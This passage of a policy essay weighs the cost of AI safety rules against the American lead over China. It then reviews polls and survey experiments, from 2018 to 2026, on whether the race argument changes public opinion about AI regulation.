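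Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about superintelligence, but that does not make a long American pause safe. A country seven or eight months behind does not need a national sprint to overtake a leader that has stopped for a year.

### What narrow safety rules cost

Alexander tried to put a number on the drag from safety rules. He meant rules about catastrophic risks, leaving aside bias and copyright, and he took as his examples California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposal for a federal law by the policy analyst Dean Ball. They ask roughly the same things of the largest developers:

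- publish a safety policy and the document that sets out what the model may and may not do;
- test whether the model could help someone attack infrastructure or build a biological weapon, and tell the government if it could;
- leave whistleblowers alone.

To estimate the cost of the tests, he looked at two non-profits that do similar work, METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets he estimated at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same. He estimated that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for outside audits and location checks on chips, the rules that campaigners would probably ask for next.

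He weighed this against an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power, which he estimated was worth one to two years. A 2 percent increase in the cost of training would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 to one. His figures can also be used to estimate this loss in time, if each tenfold advantage in computing power is worth the same number of months.

| Rules | Added training cost | Computing advantage left | Lead lost |
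|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 to 1 | None |
| Tests and disclosure | 1% | 9.9 to 1 | 2 to 3 days |
| The same, with audits and chip checks | 2% | 9.8 to 1 | 3 to 6 days |
| Ten rules, each costing 10% | 100% | 5 to 1 | 4 to 7 months |

The last row shows Alexander's own worst case, in which his estimate is off by a factor of ten and Congress passes ten such rules, reducing the lead by about 30 percent. The measured lead is seven or eight months, shorter than he assumed, so the 2 percent case would now reduce it by about two days and the worst case by a little over two months.

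The calculation is weakest where it converts delay into money. A rule that makes a company wait 30 days takes 30 days, however small the testing budget. The effect on a company's technical lead depends heavily on when the wait comes. The Chinese tests apply to products for the public, and the 30 days in Trump's order also come before release, so a company can keep training its next model during either wait. It may lose sales and users, but its technical lead shrinks little unless it needs the revenue or customer feedback to build the next model. A rule that stopped training for 30 days would shorten a seven-month lead by about a seventh. The calculation also doesn't apply to the slowdowns that Amodei and Sanders called for in September 2026, because the whole purpose of those slowdowns is to take time.

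Chip policy matters far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much with generous chip sales. Sacks opposed safety rules because of the race with China, but he also worked to loosen the chip controls. He could reply that sales keep China dependent on American suppliers, as Nvidia argues. But anyone who considers a 2 percent loss intolerable should be very confident that this argument is right.

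Some safety rules may even lengthen the American lead. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and stealing a model is the quickest way for a rival to catch up. Alexander also hopes that American caution would strengthen the people in China who want more caution there, which is possible but much harder to check.

Sheehan argues that if Chinese companies could nearly catch up under heavy rules, American ones can compete under light ones. He attributes the catching up to talent and engineering, not to the rules. China's record shows that companies can progress quickly from behind despite strict testing before release. It doesn't show how much the same tests would slow a company at the frontier, which has to discover things that followers can copy.

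### Broad and conflicting rules

The strongest objection to this calculation is that it covers only the cheapest rules. Astral Codex Ten concedes this and gives the example of the Colorado AI Act of 2024. As passed, it required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions about people to assess it every year for "algorithmic discrimination", tell the people affected and let them appeal. OpenAI could easily afford this, but a small clinic might decide not to use AI, and a start-up selling to clinics might lose its market.

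None of this appears in a training budget, and ten times as many chips would not make up for it. It would also hurt the use of AI throughout the economy, which is where China hopes to win. Abiri, who generally thinks good rules help innovation, gives a similar warning from finance. The Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the 2008 crash, added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs, and many small banks stopped offering mortgages or credit lines.

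Conflicting state laws add to the burden, and Sacks, like Cruz and Altman, has warned of a patchwork. In a Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussion, Jon Bateman answered that states had passed far fewer AI laws than people claimed. He said most of these laws govern the use of AI within a state's own borders, in fields that states have long regulated, such as workplace discrimination. He found few glaring examples of overreach. His answer is fair for the laws of 2025, but it can't rule out worse ones later.

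The burden of a rule depends mostly on how many organisations have to obey it and whether they must wait for permission. By that standard, a yearly assessment for every hospital is a heavier burden than a safety test for five companies. The heavier kind of rule may still be worth having. This kind of rule can give a rejected job applicant a reason and an appeal, which the safety test does not, and a legislature could reasonably accept slower adoption in return.

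China may soon pass a comprehensive AI law, which would test whether broad rules slow adoption. Sheehan thought China's narrow rules worked better than the EU's single broad law. A comprehensive law would give up some of the flexibility of those narrow rules, and if it slowed adoption in China, American opponents of broad rules would have better evidence than they have now.

### Whether deregulation buys security

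Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues against the idea that a country should drop its safeguards now and restore them once it has won the AI race. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three beliefs: that a lead will last, that rules materially slow developers, and that winning makes a country safer even if it was careless along the way.

His best argument connects the first belief to the third. AI capabilities spread within months through published research, stolen files, job changes and cheaper training. A country that rushes out a model able to help design a pathogen gains only a brief advantage before its rival and various criminals can do the same. He expects this to bring more hacking and disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually general AI that nobody controls. If both countries rush to get ahead,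 each removes its own protections and neither gains, hence the term "mutually assured deregulation".

Abiri's argument is persuasive for dangers that spread, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But he goes too far in describing the bargain as permanent risk for temporary benefit, because a legislature can restore most rules. His argument is also weaker against anyone who expects a lead of a few months to become decisive.

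Another difficulty is that American safeguards apply only to American models. If a Chinese company releases an open-weight model without a filter for dangerous biology, a terrorist can use that model instead. China's tests concentrate on what a chatbot tells the public, so a model could pass them on political questions and still be dangerous. Part of the answer is that the leading country's models are the most dangerous while its lead lasts, so rules for them still reduce the danger for some months. During that time governments can also fix flaws in software and screen orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whichever country's model an attacker uses.

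Abiri's evidence that rules speed up innovation is his weakest. British financial start-ups that joined a regulator's "sandbox", where they could test products under supervision, raised 15 percent more money, but the regulator chose which firms to admit. The median American drug review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and made companies pay fees towards the work. This shows that a well-staffed regulator works faster, but not that drugs reach patients sooner with a review than without one. His survey of investors who want clear rules was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. The safer conclusion is that a competent regulator can keep delays short, and that any remaining delay has to be justified on security grounds.

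### Surveillance as a source of data

If mass surveillance gives a state data that improves its AI, then banning it would slow a democracy's AI development, and the argument for speeding up AI would conflict with the argument for limiting it. Zuckerberg's 2018 remark about face recognition leaned toward this view, as did OpenAI's complaint about China's "unfettered access to data".

The claim is most plausible for surveillance tools. A company that supplies cameras to the police may be able to train its software on millions of faces filmed in crowds and bad light, which a foreign competitor cannot do. Chinese firms probably gain from this in face recognition and in tracking people through a city.

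Frontier models learn mostly from text and computer code, and then from practice on tasks with answers that a program can check. Footage of pedestrians in Xinjiang doesn't help a model learn to repair software. Chinese developers complain in public about a shortage of chips, and some train their models on the answers of American models, which suggests that the police have not given them better data.

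The Chinese state also makes some of the data it could offer less useful. Companies have to screen their training material for forbidden content, and censors remove arguments before anyone can learn from them. Wang mentions deleted articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools. People who expect the police to read their messages write less freely, so their messages are a poor guide to what they think.

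Video may become more valuable as companies train robots, a field in which China is strong, though footage of factory work would be more useful than footage of pedestrians. For now, a democracy that bans mass surveillance will have worse surveillance tools and may solve fewer crimes, but it probably loses very little of its lead in frontier models.

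## What polls and experiments show about persuasion

Politicians and companies invoke the race with China partly because they expect it to persuade people, whatever the actual drawbacks of safety rules. Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI and China, but a poll shows only what people think once they have heard the question. To find out whether an argument changes minds, a researcher has to show it to one randomly chosen group, withhold it from another and compare their answers.

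### The 2018 experiment

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a test of this kind on the race argument in a survey for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. They questioned 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, and published the results in January 2019. The center's *Executive summary* describes the survey.

Everyone first read that, according to "leading analysts", an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. A control group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short articles, which the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* reproduces:

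- The nationalism article said that military and industry leaders wanted far more public investment to stay ahead of China, and quoted a leaked memo comparing China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war risks article warned that both countries might deploy military AI they could not control, and quoted Elon Musk on a third world war.
- The common humanity article gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking, who said researchers could still create AI "for the good of the world".

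Participants then rated their agreement with two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

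| Group | People | Agreed on investing | Disagreed on investing | Agreed on cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalism | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risks | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% |

The nationalism article, which made the race argument, had no detectable effect. With about 500 people in each group, a difference of less than roughly six points could be due to chance, so the article may have changed a few people's minds, but it did not cause a large shift.

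Only the war risks article had a measurable effect. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the article reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. That figure is the relative fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to about 0.45. The share of people who agreed fell by only three points.

Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning about an arms race has to explain the trade-offs, and they suggested testing op-eds or videos on how military investment makes cooperation less likely. People who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation (the correlation between the two views was −0.05). But wanting both may have been reasonable, because the United States signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union while it was still building weapons.

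The experiment is a limited guide to the present debate. The control group had also just read about an arms race with China, so Zhang and Dafoe measured what an argument adds when people already have the rivalry in mind. The nationalism article included a call for public investment and did not mention domestic rules or repression in China.

### Newer tests

Since then, researchers have mostly run experiments on different questions. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences* (2025), Columbia political scientist Yujin Zhang and coauthor Zu described a pilot with 199 Americans. Participants read about a popular new technology and said whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. The researchers randomly varied whether the technology's owner was American or foreign, whether it was friendly or a competitor, and whether its country held free elections.

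People were less willing to encourage foreign technology. Whether the owner's country was a democracy made no clear difference on average. The results on rivalry are hard to use because they conflict. The table of averages shows less support for a competitor's technology than for a friend's, but the statistical model's estimate has the opposite sign. The planned full study would have 2,200 participants each in the United States and China. Even that study would test whether people want to keep a rival's products out, which someone could want without wanting looser rules for American companies.

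Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the resemblance argument. A simple one could have two groups read about Slotkin's proposed ban on monitoring people without an individual reason. One group would also read about the detention software in Xinjiang, and the other about American agencies buying location data. If the group that read about Xinjiang supported the ban more strongly, the comparison with China would be more persuasive than the domestic example.

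Participants in the 2018 survey rated 13 problems with AI for likelihood and importance, and surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties ranked highest. The description of that problem mentioned governments, companies and employers but not China, which hints that the comparison with China may not be needed.

### Two polls from 2024

In 2024 two groups with opposite aims asked Americans about China and AI. The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, polled 1,040 people in late June and shared the results with TIME. America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative polling project, wrote in a summary with advice on using its data that the threat of a Chinese lead "can soften support for restrictions".

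| Pollster | Choice favouring speed | Choice favouring caution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Move "as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | "A careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Caution: 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans |
| AI Policy Institute | Build powerful AI quickly to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | Use the American advantage to stop any country from building it | Speed 23%, caution 50% |
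| America's New Majority Project, first time | Policies that allow rapid development | Policies that limit it | Speed 19%, caution 66% |
| America's New Majority Project, after raising China | The same | The same | Speed 33%, caution 50% |

The AI Policy Institute worded both questions so that fear of foreign enemies favored caution. A voter worried about China could choose the careful approach and feel safer from China as well. The cautious option in the second question offered such a voter even more, because the United States would prevent every other country from building powerful AI. Respondents could choose caution in either question without accepting a Chinese lead.

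America's New Majority Project told poll respondents that slowing AI development at home could make China and its Communist Party the world leader. It then asked whether rapid development at home or a Chinese lead was the greater risk to Americans' safety, and 43 percent chose the Chinese lead. The question is worded as if slowing down would make the United States lose its lead, which is the most disputed premise.

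The two polls differ less than their headlines suggest. Before mentioning China to respondents, America's New Majority Project found a large majority for limits, much as the AI Policy Institute did. Support was similar among Republicans (66 percent) and Democrats (64 percent). After hearing about China, half of its respondents still wanted limits.

The rise from 19 to 33 percent is the best evidence that mentioning China wins people over to faster development. It probably overstates the effect, because the pollster asked the same people twice without a control group, and some may have changed their answer because they could tell the purpose of the second question. Still, 14 points is a large rise, and it does not necessarily contradict the 2018 result, because the control group in that experiment had also heard about China.

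### Asking people to pay for rules

In newer polls, people have had to choose between stricter AI rules and the American lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if they might give China the lead, and more Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. In a Change Research survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025, a majority favored stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally, but most also wanted the United States to keep its lead and slow China down.

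For the Napolitan News Service (2026) survey, pollster Scott Rasmussen asked 1,000 registered voters a similar question in March 2026, whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI "with limited government regulation" or imposing strict regulations "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Forty-three percent said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33 percent said strict regulation was, and 23 percent were not sure.

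In 2024, 43 percent thought a Chinese lead was the greater danger, and in 2026 the same share thought lightly regulated companies were. The wording must explain part of the change. The alternative to a Chinese lead was "rapid development" in the first poll and companies with few rules in the second, and companies are easier to distrust. But opinion of AI was also getting worse. The share of voters Rasmussen polled who called programs like ChatGPT bad for America rose from 28 percent in July 2025 to 39 percent in March 2026. Nobody asked both questions in the same month, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effect of changing opinion.

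The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, shows the effect of wording more clearly. When the choice was between a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 21 percent did. A supporter and an opponent of a pause could therefore both quote the survey accurately. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a similar drop in support for banning a local data centre, from 57 to 38 percent, when the other choice was a data centre with safeguards.

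The institute's polling also produced a result that people who make the race argument can quote. When asked which goal mattered more, 71 percent of voters chose "keeping powerful AI technology out of the hands of America's enemies" and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17 percent chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Companies often present those two goals as one, but here voters had to choose between them. The result supports export controls much better than it supports deregulation.

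The institute asked about sharing safety standards with other countries after giving people opponents' usual objection, the fear that adversaries like China would "continue developing AI without restrictions". Support was 55 percent and opposition 26 percent. A month earlier, Fox News (2026) had asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently, and they split 51 to 49. Fox's question presented independence as the alternative to cooperation, and many Americans value independence for its own sake.

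It is harder to persuade people to support cooperation with China itself. In the 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance*, found that people who think AI benefits society and who support international cooperation trust rivals more. This correlation doesn't show that a message about shared benefits would increase trust.

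### Hearing both sides

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland uses a method closer to a real debate. Participants read a briefing and then the best arguments for and against a proposal. Experts on each side review these arguments beforehand. In its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults considered whether AI that makes important decisions about people should have to pass a test before use. Sixty percent found it convincing that too much caution would hurt innovation, but 79 percent ended up favouring the tests.

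The same participants also considered a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. One argument against it, a military version of the race argument, was that the United States and its allies would be restricting themselves and could give an advantage to enemies who use such weapons. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against the treaty convincing. Even so, 74 percent supported it, including three-quarters of Republicans. Overall support had been 81 percent in 2024.

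Many people, then, can find the race argument persuasive and still reject its conclusion because they find the opposing argument stronger. The method can't show how many people the argument caused to change their minds, since everyone read it before answering. The participants also came from panels of people who had signed up to take surveys.

### What questions about leadership measure

In the spring of 2025, RAND asked 2,000 members of its survey panel to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports that 37 percent answered 10 and 72 percent answered 6 or more. The answers were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned they would be about Chinese leadership. RAND took this as "a resounding yes" to the view that AI is a race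 the country must win.

The result looks more modest in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. Asked how important it was for the United States to be "the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence", 43 percent said extremely or very important, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too important or not at all important. Adding the "somewhat" group to the first gives 77 percent, close to RAND's 72 percent. Public opinion may have changed little between the two surveys, and the headline figure depends on whether the analyst counts the "somewhat" group.

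Neither survey asked what people would give up for American leadership in AI. The questionnaire published by Pew Research Center (2026) mentions no tradeoff, and people tend to call a good thing important when they don't have to give anything up for it. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians and other artists who want limits on AI. The poll compared the popularity of guardrails with that of American leadership, but one person can strongly support both, so the comparison doesn't show what people would give up for leadership.

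Pew also asked which country was ahead. Twelve percent said the United States, 36 percent said China, 18 percent said the two were about level, and a third were not sure. The United States is in fact ahead on the measured performance of the best models. Participants in the 2018 survey made a similar mistake, tending to rate Chinese AI research above American.

More than half of Pew's respondents thought the United States had no lead, which affects how to read polls that ask whether people would give it up. Some of the Change Research voters who chose stricter rules may have believed there was no lead to lose. The same belief could equally make others more anxious to catch up, and no pollster has asked both questions and compared the answers.

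Poll questions about leadership also omit the part of the race argument that concerns values. Someone who tells Pew that leadership is very important may be thinking of Cruz's warning about Chinese surveillance and propaganda, or of jobs or missiles. RAND found that people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead, and suggested that many of them were drawn by the technology's opportunities. If so, their reasons for wanting America to lead would apply equally if the rival were a democracy.

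### An experiment in seven countries

Opinion in China matters to the race argument as well, because opponents of a slowdown assume that nobody there would want one. In December 2025 Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

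- whether the aim was to protect people from harm by AI or to strengthen innovation;
- whether governments or technology companies wrote the rules;
- whether the rules were national or international.

Because the features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could measure how much each one affected the choice. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. This preference was much the same for workplaces, policing and war. The United States was among the countries where it was strongest. Wealthy, highly educated people in senior jobs had a weaker preference for safety.

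In China the difference was in the same direction, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.072, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). Chinese respondents were still among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general. They preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference. This is some evidence against the idea that only Westerners worry about AI, but it doesn't show much about what Beijing would agree to.

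The proposals did not mention any rival. An American who prefers safety to innovation in the abstract might choose differently if told that China would choose innovation, and the 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project suggests that some would.

### From answers to votes

Most of these pollsters asked about losing the lead without saying how much of it would be lost. Scott Alexander estimated that tests, audits and chip checks would shorten the lead by a few days, while a year's pause could give up all of it. A voter who accepts stricter rules "even if China takes the lead" would presumably accept a rule that shortens the lead by three days. A voter who refuses might accept that rule too, but the poll answers don't show this. Pollsters could learn more by naming a rule, estimating the delay in days or months, and asking whether the rule was worth it.

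A forced choice also doesn't measure how much people care. In early 2026, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults found that 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (*AI Topline*, 2026). The center did not ask whether they would vote against a politician over the issue. Someone can sincerely want stricter rules and still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration.

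The fight over state AI laws shows that public opinion and policy are only loosely connected. In June 2026 only 16 percent of likely voters, and 20 percent of Republicans, told the AI Policy Institute that states should not be allowed to regulate AI. That fits the Senate's 99–1 vote the year before, but not the executive order Trump signed five months after that vote. He could sign it partly because few voters were likely to punish his party for it.
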